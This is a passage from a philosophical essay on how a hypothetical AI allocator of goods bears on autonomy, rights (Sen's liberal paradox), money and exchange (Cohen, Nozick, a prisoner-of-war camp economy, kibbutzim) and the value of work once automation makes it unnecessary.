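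These objections are stronger against an allocator than against a cafeteria, which puts the fruit at the same height for everyone. The planner could learn that the woman never sends food back when she is tired, and deliver lentils only on those evenings. She could still refuse them, but the planner would have picked the evenings when she won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she is unaware of it and, once aware, would reject it and stop responding to it. By this test, the lentils would probably limit the woman's autonomy. A default that comes with an explanation, and that she can change in advance for every evening, probably wouldn't. She might still keep the default out of laziness, so the planner would sometimes have to ask her to find out what she prefers.

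### Sen's liberal paradox

An allocator might also overrule someone because of what other people want. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen starts from a familiar complaint about majority voting, that society should let you have pink walls even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. He then shows that letting people decide such things can conflict with the Pareto principle, Arrow's condition that a unanimous preference prevails. The conflict is surprising because, as *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) notes, economists have treated that principle as almost beyond dispute for about a century.

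In Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude could read it, Lewd could read it, or it could go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would otherwise like to read it himself, and thinks it a waste if nobody does.

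| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose that each man decides whether he himself reads the book:

1. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does, so his preference decides. Society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, so his preference decides. Society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
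3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, so does society.
4. Society therefore ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Whatever it chooses, it ranks something else higher.

Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of individual rankings, obey the Pareto principle, give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each, and always avoid such cycles. The rights requirement is very weak, since it is met if just two people in a society can each choose the colour of their own walls.

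An allocator could not escape the conflict by gathering more data. Each step of the argument uses only the fact that someone prefers one option to another, so it makes no difference how strongly Prude or Lewd feels. Comparing people's well-being therefore doesn't help here, though it offers a way around Arrow's theorem. Mapping Ignorance describes a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can return even when each person describes the options in his own way. Prude might call the book filth, for example, while Lewd might call it literature.

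### Waiving rights and ignoring meddlers

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading, Lewd will exercise his own right and read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better by giving up his right. This removes step 1, so there is no cycle and Prude reads.

This seems reasonable if Prude really agrees to it. But under Gibbard's rule, the right lapses whenever his preferences have a certain pattern, even if he does nothing. That is much like taking Ann's kidney because she would have said yes. Even a real agreement would be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to check that Prude was reading the book rather than staring at the pages, and that Lewd wasn't reading it in secret.

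Sen favored disregarding some preferences. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes his idea of a liberal individual, who asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's decisions about their own affairs. If Prude were liberal in this sense, he would still hate the thought of Lewd reading the book but would ask the allocator to ignore this preference. Step 3 would then fail, and Lewd would read the book. One liberal person is enough in this example, but the solution doesn't help if both men insist that all their preferences count.

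### Rights as limits and as permitted moves

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued, against Sen, that rights limit which options are left for society to rank, rather than determining how society ranks them. Once Prude has decided not to read and Lewd has decided to read, the matter is settled, and nobody needs a social ranking of the outcomes. The economist M. J. Farrell similarly argued in 1976 that a liberal would say society has no choice to make about Prude's reading, rather than that Prude's preference should determine society's choice.

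The single copy complicates this reply, because somebody has to decide who gets it. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, describe Sen's example as an ordinary problem of allocating a scarce object, which is a poor model of the right to choose what one reads. An allocator could print a second copy. Each man could then decide for himself whether to read the book, though it would also be possible for both to read it.

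Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, develop this idea with game theory. They treat a right as a set of moves a person may make, together with limits on how others may respond, and the outcome is whatever results from everyone's moves. In their example, Ann and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other prefers. Ben would most like to wear blue while Ann wears white, and would least like them both to wear blue. To avoid that, he wears white, and so does Ann. Ben would now rather be in blue, so by Sen's definition society has failed to respect his right. Yet he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered. They seem right that his freedom consists in making the choice, not in getting the outcome he prefers.

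The new definition doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose there are two copies of the book, and these scores reflect what each man wants:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 |
| Only Prude reads | −1 | 2 |
| Only Lewd reads | −2 | 1 |
| Both read | −3 | 3 |

Prude is 1 point better off not reading, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd is 1 point better off reading, whatever Prude does. If both are free to choose, only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. Gotoh and colleagues note that theorists have proved several versions of Sen's result for rights defined as permitted moves. Sen's own version looks like a contradiction in what society prefers, whereas the version with permitted moves is a familiar inefficiency, in which two people making their own choices end up with less than they could have had.

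It is also hard to say which responses a right forbids. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker for laziness but not for being a Muslim. Both cases involve the same act, so a list of forbidden acts could not distinguish them. They suggest looking at what the employer would have done if the worker had chosen another religion.

A threat can also violate a right even if no one carries it out. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a law lets women go out alone, but a husband has decided to punish his wife if she does. She values staying at home at 100 and going out and being punished at 10, so she stays at home. If she valued going out unpunished at only 40, she would have stayed at home anyway, and they doubt that he has violated her right. If she valued it at 120, only the threat keeps her at home, and they think he has violated it.

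This applies to the right to refuse a dinner. If people who refuse dinners wait longer for a flat, most may soon stop refusing, and the lack of complaints in the record will look like contentment. Inspectors could test for this by running the allocator on two copies of a person's file that differ only in how often she has refused dinner, then comparing the flats it assigns.

### What an allocator should rank

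An allocator that maximises one ranking of whole outcomes will sometimes have to overrule people in their private lives. With two copies of the book, a utilitarian allocator would choose "only Prude reads", which has the highest total (1), and would have to make Prude read and stop Lewd. A maximin allocator would choose "nobody reads", where the worst-off man has 0, and would have to take Lewd's copy away. If the allocator left both men alone, the result would be "only Lewd reads", which no rule that obeys the Pareto principle can select.

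The allocator could include rights in the ranking by counting each violation as a loss. Suppose overruling Ann about her pink walls counts as a loss of 10 points, including her own annoyance. If 20,000 neighbours would each gain 0.001 points from seeing white walls, their gains would total 20 points, and the allocator would paint her walls white. A larger penalty would protect her only until enough people preferred white walls to outweigh it.

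An allocator that works around personal decisions would let Ann choose the colour of her walls. It would rank only what remains, such as how much paint to make or when to open the bay to swimmers. Sometimes this would lead to an outcome that everyone liked less than another, as it does for Prude and Lewd. The loss seems worth accepting, because it arises only when people care a great deal about each other's private business, and they can often reduce it by agreement. The same limits would stop the allocator from amputating Ruth's foot, however much good it predicted.

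Someone would still have to choose which decisions to protect. Gotoh and colleagues contrast choosing a shirt with smoking in a public place, where one person's claim to smoke conflicts with another's claim to clean air. Sen argued against the game theorists in 1992 that calling rights permitted moves doesn't explain why society should permit some moves and forbid others. To explain that, he argued, we have to consider what the moves lead to. Farrell accepted that drawing the line would always be a major political issue. An allocator could estimate how far smoke drifts and whom it harms, but someone would have to tell it how much harm is enough to stop treating smoking as a personal decision.

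The line is especially hard to draw around agreements. Lewd might offer Prude two jars of honey to read the book, and Prude might accept. Each would be deciding only about his own reading and honey. But if many people made such bargains, the equal shares the allocator had handed out would become unequal.

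## What money and exchange do for freedom

An allocator could prevent such bargains by banning trade, and nobody would go hungry as a result. But Prude and Lewd would lose something, and people might lose more if money disappeared too. To judge how much, we need to know what money gives people besides the goods they buy with it.

### A claim on many things

Suppose a train ride, a sweater, a concert, a book and a restaurant meal cost £10 each. A woman with £20 can have any two of the five, which gives her ten possible pairs. If a planner sends her the pair she likes best, she gets the goods she would have bought but loses the other nine options.

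Money also lets her buy the sweater without explaining why she wants it or showing that she deserves it. A man can likewise buy stone for a monument to his god without persuading anyone that the god exists. An allocator that hands out scarce things on request may have to ask for reasons, and people with unusual purposes would find its questions hardest to answer.

Brennan-Marquez and Susser (2022), in *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets*, add that markets can protect privacy. Prices let strangers coordinate while knowing almost nothing about each other, so nobody has to collect everyone's personal details. They think this matters for autonomy because people need some time unobserved to work out how they want to live. But the benefit depends on the kind of money. Coins leave no record, while an allocator that keeps the accounts would have a record of every purchase unless the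 tokens were designed to be anonymous.

### Cohen on poverty and freedom

Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls both wanted governments to relieve poverty, but they thought that poor people lack the means to use their freedom, not freedom itself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, argues that they conceded too much to the political right. He sets out the argument he rejects as follows:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
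2. Someone without money lacks means but doesn't face interference.
3. So poverty is not a lack of freedom.

Some people on the right add that the main task of government is to protect freedom, and conclude that relieving poverty is not part of that task.

Cohen accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second. He imagines an able-bodied woman who wants to visit her sister in Glasgow but can't afford the train. If she tries to travel anyway, staff will stop her from boarding or throw her off. If she takes a sweater from a department store without paying, someone will stop her outside and take it back. In both cases other people interfere with her, and they would leave her alone if she paid. Lacking money is therefore different from having weak legs, which can keep someone at home even when nobody interferes.

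A defender of Berlin might say that the shop has a right to stop her, so its interference doesn't count as a limit on her freedom. Cohen replies that we would then have to decide who has a right to the sweater before we could say who is free. Anyone who defined freedom this way couldn't defend private property by saying it protects freedom.

### If nothing has a price

Cohen's argument might seem to favour abolishing money, since a conductor has no reason to throw anyone off a free train. If there are enough seats for everyone, abolishing fares does make the woman free to go to Glasgow, and the other passengers lose nothing.

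A society without prices can still stop people from taking trains. Cohen imagines one where the state owns everything and gives each person tickets listing what she may do, such as plough a certain field or go to a certain opera. If she tries anything else, armed force stops her. A woman without a ticket to go to Glasgow is no freer to go there than a woman who can't pay the fare. Cohen then imagines tickets that let the holder choose between sets of actions, such as A and B, or B and C. He thinks a sum of money is in effect a very general ticket of this kind. The match isn't perfect, because a shop may refuse to sell or give things away, but he thinks this rarely makes much difference.

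Full assignment resembles the simple tickets, and equal budgets resemble the tickets with alternatives. By Cohen's standard, full assignment could leave a well-fed woman as unfree to visit her sister as a penniless woman is today. Cohen does not claim that a society with money is better or worse than one without it, since every society gives people some freedoms and denies them others. When 60 people want 20 places at the bay, 40 must stay away under any system. But under equal budgets, any one of the 40 could have gone by giving up enough other things, if her budget covered the price.

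### The case against money

Karl Marx thought money distorted people's relations with each other. In manuscripts from 1844, he wrote that money gives people powers they don't have themselves, so that a lame man who can buy six horses has 24 feet. Human abilities then seem to belong to money, which is part of what he meant by alienation. In notes on the economist James Mill from the same year, he complained that people who produce for exchange care about each other's needs only as a way of getting something in return. He contrasted this with making something because another person needs it, and enjoying her use of it.

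An allocator would end the need to produce for exchange, but it wouldn't create the relationships that Marx wanted instead. When a drone brings the woman her salmon, nobody has cooked it for her. She could bake a cake for a friend, but people can already do that in an economy that uses money. Marx also recognised that abolishing money doesn't abolish the power it carries. He says, in a passage that Cohen quotes, that if you take social power from a thing, you must give it to some people to exercise over others.

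Michael Walzer's objection in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) is more limited. He worries less about unequal wealth than about people using money to buy political power, favourable verdicts or exemption from military service. He wants each kind of good to be distributed by its own rule, so that success in business doesn't also bring better medical care or a seat in parliament. This gives an allocator a reason to keep hospital beds and votes out of the token system, but little reason to get rid of tokens for salmon and concerts. It also gives us a reason to worry about full assignment. If one system handed out dinners, homes and honours, someone who lost standing in one area could lose it in all of them.

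Otto Neurath, who wanted planners to calculate in physical quantities, argued that some choices involve options that can't be compared in a single unit. For example, a society might burn more coal to spare its workers, or work harder and save the coal for later generations. The decision depends partly on what people owe their descendants and on whether solar power will improve. The philosopher John O'Neill, who has revived the argument, thinks such choices require judgement and public debate, which a price cannot replace.

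They are right about the coal, but their argument also applies to an allocator that adds up well-being scores, because such an allocator would abolish money but keep a common measure. The argument is weaker for private spending. A man who skips a concert to buy salmon can decide which he would rather have tonight without thinking that food and music are comparable in general.

### Wilt Chamberlain without money

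None of these critics has yet dealt with Lewd's two jars of honey. If people may trade, their shares will not stay equal, and Nozick based his best-known argument for free exchange on this fact. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution they consider just, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch him in a season, and he ends up with $250,000. The argument runs roughly as follows:

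1. The original distribution was just, so people were entitled to their shares.
2. If they were entitled to their shares, they could give them to whomever they liked.
3. Each fan freely chose to give Chamberlain 25 cents.
4. Everyone else still has the share they started with, so they have no complaint.
5. The new distribution is therefore just, although it is very unequal.

Nozick concludes that a society can keep shares equal only by continually stopping people from making such payments or continually taking the money back.

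The argument works just as well without money. Suppose 365 people share a house by the sea, and the allocator gives each of them one day a year. Maya, a wonderful singer, offers a private concert to anyone who gives her their day. Two hundred people accept. Maya now has 201 days, 164 people have one each, and 200 have none. Everyone who made the trade preferred the concert to their day at the house, and the other 164 still have the day they were given.

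Abundance limits how far this can go, because Maya wouldn't sing for bread she could get for free. She would want something scarce in return, but scarce things are also what give their holders power over other people.

Cohen made power central to his 1977 reply to Nozick. He argued that people outside the trades do have something to complain about, because the value of their own shares depends partly on what others hold. The 164 people who did not trade still have their day, but anyone who wants to swap June for July will probably have to deal with Maya. If she can leave her days to her children, people born later may find one family in control of the house. Each of the 200 agreed to exchange a day for a concert, not to let Maya control the house for more than half the year, and some might have refused if they had foreseen this.

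Banning the trades would restrict people's freedom, but enforcing Maya's claim does too, because somebody has to turn the others away on her 201 days. Cohen's essay on money describes a distribution of property as a distribution of rights to interfere. So we can't show that Nozick's side is right by appealing to freedom alone.

Cohen's reply is much stronger against Maya than against Lewd, since two jars of honey give Prude no control over anyone. Nozick's argument also assumes that people own their shares outright. If the allocator gives out the days again every January, Maya's advantage disappears at the end of the year. Nobody has taken anything from her, because she was only entitled to that year's days. A society could therefore allow such trades and still keep the inequality from growing, as long as people cannot keep the scarce things permanently.

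### Cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp

Radford (1945), in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, describes what happened when people with roughly equal rations were free to trade. Radford was a British economist held prisoner by the Germans during the Second World War. The permanent camps he lived in usually held between 1,200 and 2,500 people, who didn't have to work for their supplies. Apart from private parcels from home, everyone received the same amount of German rations and the same Red Cross parcels of cigarettes and food such as tinned milk, jam and chocolate.

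Trade began almost immediately. Non-smokers exchanged their cigarettes for chocolate, and Sikhs exchanged their tinned beef for other food. Within about a month, prisoners quoted prices in cigarettes, and even non-smokers accepted them to spend later. Notice boards listed what people wanted and what they offered, and a non-profit shop sold goods on the prisoners' behalf. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes, a good pastel portrait cost 30, and a laundryman charged two per garment. One prisoner ran a coffee stall and at one stage employed a chartered accountant, but he expanded too far and lost several hundred cigarettes.

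Trade let prisoners get more of what they liked from identical parcels, but it also produced inequality. According to one story, a priest traded his way round a camp in Italy with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes, and came back with both and a complete food parcel, because prices varied from place to place. Another man profited from speaking Urdu, which let him buy meat from the Sikhs and sell them butter and jam, until competitors entered the trade. Most prisoners disliked middlemen, although nearly everyone dealt with one at some point.

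The prisoners also kept some things out of the market. Red Cross toilet articles were scarce and went only to people who needed them, and trading them was against both the rules and public opinion. The camp also banned trade in German rations for a time, because several heavy smokers had become malnourished and were using up the hospital's food reserves.

Controlling prices was much harder. In 1944 the camp authorities began crossing out advertisements whose prices differed from the official ones by more than 5%. In August, supplies of parcels and cigarettes halved. Bread became more valuable and chocolate less so, but the official prices didn't keep up. Prisoners traded on the black market instead, and the authorities eventually gave up.

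Berg (2013), in *Was “Cigarette-Money” in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity Money Origination?*, doubts that the camp shows how money arises from a commodity, because the prisoners had all used money before and didn't have to invent the idea. But the first people to live under an allocator would have used money before too, which makes the camp a better guide to what they might do.

An allocator could do things the camp authorities could not, such as produce more cigarettes or leave beef out of a Sikh's parcel, and there would then be less to trade. But scarcity was not the only reason the prisoners traded. Radford reports that trade was brisk when food and cigarettes were plentiful and declined when they ran out. He ends with the arrival of American troops in April 1945, an "age of plenty" in which economic activity would be redundant because people could satisfy every want without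 effort. The camp's experience suggests that people can have much more than they need and still be far from that point.

### From common property to personal budgets

The kibbutzim, communities in Israel, did without money among their members for far longer. Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, dates the first to 1910 and most of the others to the 1930s and 1940s. Members shared income equally, had no private property and ate in communal dining halls. The founders hoped to create a new kind of human being who cared more about the group than about himself.

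Many kibbutzim later gave their members personal budgets, which let them decide for themselves what to consume. Someone who cared little about clothes could then spend more on other things, while her total share stayed the same. Many kibbutzim also began to pay members differently according to their work, and only this reform abandoned equal shares.

Abramitzky's research on kibbutzim is mainly about pay. He explains that able members of an equal-sharing community have a reason to leave for better wages elsewhere, while less able people have a reason to join. A financial crisis in the 1980s hit some kibbutzim harder than others, which let him study the effects of wealth. In *The Limits of Equality*, he finds that productive members were the most likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and remained more equal.

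This problem would be much less serious for an AI allocator, because it wouldn't depend on talented workers. The findings suggest that wealth makes equality easier to sustain. But wealth also kept people in by making it more costly to leave, so we can't assume that those who stayed were happy with every part of the system.

Personal budgets are more relevant to the allocator, since people would still disagree about how to spend a share even if robots ended the need for work. If even communities founded on sharing came to let members spend an allowance as they liked, that is some evidence that people want this kind of control. It isn't conclusive, because the communities may also have adopted budgets to discourage waste. Someone who pays for her own electricity from a fixed allowance has a reason to turn off the lights.

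### Whether tokens are money

The tokens under equal budgets work much like such an allowance. Economists usually say that people use money to pay for things, state prices and store value, and the prisoners used cigarettes in all three ways. People can state prices in tokens and pay the allocator with them, but they can't save tokens or pass them on. Marx said that the "labour-money" proposed by the reformer Robert Owen was no more money than a theatre ticket, and a defender of equal budgets could say the same about tokens.

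Radford describes paper notes that show the difference between a currency and a meal voucher. In 1944 the camp's restaurant and shop issued Bully Marks, fully backed by food, and for a short time prisoners used them alongside cigarettes throughout the camp. After the August cuts, prisoners stopped accepting the notes from each other, so the notes became little more than meal vouchers, good only for what the restaurant and shop would provide. Holders eventually received full value in coffee or prunes.

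By this test, equal budgets are not a currency, since people can't pay each other with tokens. But tokens give their holder most of the freedom Cohen attributes to money, since she can still choose among the ten pairs of goods without explaining why. Tokens also avoid much of what worries Walzer, because nobody can build up a fortune in them. An allocator could therefore abolish currency and keep prices and budgets.

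However, it would be difficult to stop a currency from returning. On Sunday night, Ann could spend her last tokens on coffee, which keeps, and on Monday she could trade it for honey. If enough people did this, coffee would become money, as cigarettes did in the camp. In a plan by the economist Daniel Saros, people list their needs in a general catalogue and get discounts for accurate predictions. Brennan-Marquez and Susser argue that this would similarly create a market in entitlements to goods, even without ordinary money.

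The allocator could ban trade in coffee, but it would then have to watch what people did with the coffee in their own cupboards. It seems better to let them trade, because a small market in coffee does little harm. If someone used coffee to gain control of the house by the sea, the allocator could restrict trade in the house and still allow trade in coffee.

### Whether autonomy needs markets

In *Why Markets?*, a review of Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's *Radical Markets*, Dagan (2019) argues that markets are valuable mainly because they help people direct their own lives. Markets let people sell what they have and leave a bad situation, use contracts to enlist strangers in their projects, and pursue very different aims without having to agree on which are worthwhile. Posner and Weyl imagine computers that learn what people like and send them whatever they should consume. Dagan argues that such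 computers would make markets redundant if markets only served to satisfy preferences.

Dagan accepts that computers could take over some ordinary shopping, but he is much more protective of homes and work because people build their lives around them. Under one of Posner and Weyl's proposals, people would set a price on each thing they own, pay tax on that price and have to sell to anyone who offered it. Dagan objects that a person must be able to refuse even a generous offer for her home, since she can't plan far ahead if anyone can buy it tomorrow. He also sets conditions on markets: they must be open to everyone, everyone must have the minimum they need to make real choices, and the law must stop people from signing away their ability to start again.

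Brennan-Marquez and Susser suggest that an economy without markets could serve autonomy even better. To be autonomous, people need the means to act as well as a range of options, and markets distribute the means very unequally. Someone who can get food and shelter only by selling her labour has to accept whatever terms the market offers. A planner could free her from this, but without markets it might need extensive surveillance to learn what people want, which could itself take away their freedom. Brennan-Marquez and Susser therefore take mixed systems seriously. They doubt that markets should distribute necessities such as food, housing, health care and education, but see a good case for markets in books, music and films, because these choices reveal so much about a person.

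Hebenton and Martin O'Neill (2024), in *Freedom, State, and Market*, complain that political philosophers too often treat markets and planning as mutually exclusive. The two sides of this debate are fairly close in practice. Dagan would let a computer handle some routine purchases, and Brennan-Marquez and Susser would keep markets for some personal purchases. They disagree mainly about whether the market should be a foundation of society or an optional tool.

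The case for treating money and exchange as tools becomes stronger when nobody needs to work. Today, savings or a wage may let a woman leave a cruel employer or husband. If an AI allocated goods, she could leave without either, as long as she had a right to move and the AI gave her a home elsewhere when she asked for one. She would not need a market to do this.

Contracts are harder to replace. Suppose Maya wants four musicians to rehearse with her every day for a year. The allocator can supply the instruments and a room, but it can't make the musicians want to come. Under full assignment or equal budgets, she may have little to offer them except the pleasure of playing. A court could enforce their promise to attend even if no money were involved, but payment might persuade a musician who would rather go sailing to make that promise when friendship doesn't. Autonomy therefore seems to require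 that people can make reliable agreements, and exchange makes many more of them possible. A guaranteed floor allows this most easily, because Maya could pay the musicians to do a job while the allocator met everyone's basic needs, so none of them would need the wages.

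## What people lose or gain when work is unnecessary

Suppose a musician rehearses with Maya every day for wages he doesn't need. He is paid, he makes an effort, and he gives Maya something she can't do without. These often go together, but an activity can have some of them without the others. A man who studies chess openings all evening makes an effort, though nobody pays him or needs the result. A father looking after his baby meets a need without pay. Some office workers earn good salaries for writing reports that nobody reads.

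Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2024), in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, count an activity as work if it produces goods or services that other people find useful or necessary for their reasonable plans. Selling ice cream and doing unpaid housework are both work, but going for a jog isn't. An allocator that only abolished wages would leave people with just as much of this work to do. If it also had enough robots to do that work, it would leave them very little. They could still put effort into whatever they liked, but it would be much harder to find anything that other people needed from them.

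Robots could also take over dangerous or unpleasant jobs such as mining, deep-sea fishing and cleaning sewers, and nobody would have to obey a bad boss in order to eat. However, workers would lose some of their power if they could no longer strike. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite research showing that Black workers in the United States are 39% more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers 27% more likely, so automating dangerous jobs would also reduce a racial and ethnic inequality.

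### Four goods of work other than money

Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, argue that jobs offer four important goods besides pay. Excellence means developing a skill or accomplishing something with it. Social contribution means doing something useful for society. Community means doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms, and recognition means having other people's regard. A job can provide some of these without the others, as their examples show:

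| Good | A job that may lack it | Where people might find it without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence | A post that doesn't suit the worker's talents | Sport, music or scholarship |
| Social contribution | Skilled but destructive financial speculation | Helping people in ways that robots can't |
| Community | Digging graves alone | Choirs, clubs and congregations |
| Recognition | Selling honest insurance in an industry with a bad name | Anything that other people admire |

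Gheaus and Herzog think a just society would give everyone a fair chance of finding these goods at work. People want them badly and can't buy them, and most people work so many hours that they have little chance of finding them elsewhere. This last reason would disappear if nobody needed a job. Gheaus and Herzog accept that much shorter hours, or a basic income, would weaken the case for providing these goods through employment. Their argument therefore supports improving jobs while people need them, but it doesn't give an allocator a reason to preserve them.

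Some of the goods of work might be easier to find outside it. Tyssedal (2023), in *Good Work*, gives the example of someone who wants to develop her talent for abstract thinking. She might become a professor of mathematics, but she would have more time for mathematics if she didn't have to mark essays and sit on committees.

It is less clear that hobbies could replace the community people find at work. Colleagues often have to get along with people they would never have chosen as friends. Tyssedal also allows that deliberating together requires a serious subject, and that work and politics may be best suited to providing one. A patient may die if a hospital team performs badly, whereas a choir's bad performance disappoints its members. An allocator could find everyone a choir, but the members wouldn't have the same sense of shared responsibility as the hospital team unless something important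 depended on their singing.

### Whether games are enough

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where nobody has to do anything, and argued that people there would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole. She could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because there would be no golf without them. A man who loves building houses could likewise keep building them as a game after robots had housed everyone.

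John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), accepts that automation will deprive people of many chances to achieve things, and proposes games as a replacement, including games in virtual worlds. His argument, which draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, is roughly this:

1. Achievement is good for people partly because it takes skill to overcome difficulties.
2. Games can be as difficult as jobs and require as much skill.
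3. So games can provide much of the value of achievement, even if their goals are trivial.

In *Work, Play, Reality*, Ober and Tasioulas doubt that achievement is the main value of games, because factory workers who kick a ball around at lunchtime do it for fun. They also think that an achievement needs a worthwhile end as well as a difficult challenge. Getting a ball into a hole is not worth much in itself, so being good at golf can't replace what most nurses, plumbers and teachers achieve at work.

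The objection about fun applies to casual players but not to someone who trains for ten years to win a tournament. The objection about worthwhile ends is more convincing. If one woman trains to lift heavy weights and another trains just as hard to carry people out of burning buildings, most of us would think the second has achieved more. But people can pursue many worthwhile ends without a job, such as writing beautiful music, learning history or making a garden. So this objection counts more against a life of golf than against a life without employment.

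A harder problem arises when people pursue a worthwhile end that a machine would have brought about anyway. Suppose a doctor cures a patient whom a robot could and would have cured just as well. She has used her skill to do something worthwhile, so she seems to meet Ober and Tasioulas's definition of achievement. But the patient didn't need her, and she may feel that she is only playing at being a doctor. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns make the same point about building houses as a game, since anyone who needed a house would ask the robots for one.

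Suits saw the problem too, since his Grasshopper fears that some people in utopia would decide their lives were worthless if they came to believe they were only playing games. People can still achieve things without jobs, but they may also want their efforts to make a difference.

### Whether people need to be needed

Tyssedal asks how anyone could want to work for its own sake when other people's needs determine what the work is. His answer is that people can value actively doing something for others, as well as the result. Someone who cares only about the result should be just as happy if food fell from the sky. He imagines a society where everyone has to do about two hours of dull factory work a day, and thinks its members might prefer this to the Garden of Eden because it gives them a way to help each other.

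This is plausible as long as somebody has to do the factory work. But if robots could do it at no cost, and people kept them switched off so that they could go on packing each other's dinners, the packing would no longer help anyone and would become a dull game. Tyssedal's example gives people a reason to value the necessary work that remains, which he thinks automation will never completely remove, but not a good reason to create more.

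Wanting to be needed is somewhat uncomfortable, because it depends on other people lacking something. A nurse who cares about her patients would welcome a pill that cured them all, even if she then missed the ward terribly. Her loss would be real, but withholding the pill to spare her would be wrong.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that people might eventually stop feeling this loss. They argue that contributing matters to self-respect today because everyone depends on everyone else's work, and that people could base their self-respect on something else if robots did nearly all of it. This seems right about status but less convincing about the desire to help, which doesn't depend on any view about how society works. People born under an allocator might also stop wanting to be useful only because they had no chance to be. That would be an adaptive preference, so their contentment wouldn't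 prove that they had lost nothing.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns also say that playing golf with a depressed friend is not a social contribution of the relevant kind, because society doesn't depend on it. That may be a reasonable way to distinguish work from leisure, but it excludes some of the help people most want to give. The friend may need company from someone who has known him for 20 years, which a robot can't provide.

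In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines machines that also make many unpaid activities pointless. Nobody would need to exercise to stay healthy, for instance, if a pill worked better. But some purposes would survive because they require a particular person's effort. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer won't do. People could therefore give each other purposes, but only if they really care who does something. If your friend asks you to sing just so that you have something to do, you have much less reason to practise.

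Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther (2023) agree with Danaher that automation would deprive people of achievements, but they don't consider virtual games an adequate substitute. They think life without paid work could still be meaningful enough if people did unpaid social work and spent time appreciating things of value, such as art. Ober and Tasioulas are wary of replacing work with enjoyment because, as Aristotelians, they prioritise developing excellences of character and intellect. But a person can develop these by reading a difficult novel or visiting a sick neighbour, so they disagree with Knell and Rüther less than it first appears.

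### Sharing the work that remains

Visiting the sick may be one of the last kinds of work that robots can't take over. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns distinguish functional care, such as feeding and washing people, from affective care, which meets their emotional needs. They expect robots to manage most functional care but not affective care, because affective care requires empathy and respect that a machine doesn't feel. The two kinds of care are also hard to separate. For example, a parent who drives a child to baseball practice provides transport but also talks with the child on the way.

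If this is right, the allocator has to consider who does the caring. Suppose 1,000 adults live in a town that needs 4,000 hours of affective care a week. If they share it equally, each does four hours. If the town's 500 women do it all, each does eight. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think the second arrangement would be unjust even if the women found the work rewarding, because social expectations would have pushed them into it while the men enjoyed the benefits.

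Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that more free time would solve the problem. In the Australian figures they cite, fathers who stay at home while their partners earn the income do 19 hours of childcare a week, and their working partners do 21. The gap is much larger when both parents have jobs, with fathers doing 12 hours and mothers 23. The comparison doesn't show that free time causes the difference, since men who choose to stay at home may be unusually keen on childcare. But it gives some reason to be less pessimistic than they are.

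Their remedy is to require everyone to do a fair share of care, either in their own families or for strangers. They defend this coercion by arguing that people who refuse take advantage of those who do the work. They acknowledge that some people forced to provide care would be bad at it or uninterested.

This concession damages Althorpe and Finneron-Burns's case more than they acknowledge. They think robots can't do the work because robots don't feel anything for the person in their care. But a bored man who visits a stranger because the law requires it may not feel anything either. Compulsion could divide the washing and feeding fairly, but robots could already do those tasks. For affective care, it would be better to teach boys and girls to look after people, as they also propose, and to share out the tasks that don't depend on affection. Under a guaranteed floor, people could also offer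 carers something in return.

### Evidence from people without work

The classic study of life without jobs is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it soon afterwards, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. Men drifted around the streets and lost track of time, while women were still busy running their homes. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who wanted her factory job back for more than the money, because at home alone "one isn't really alive".

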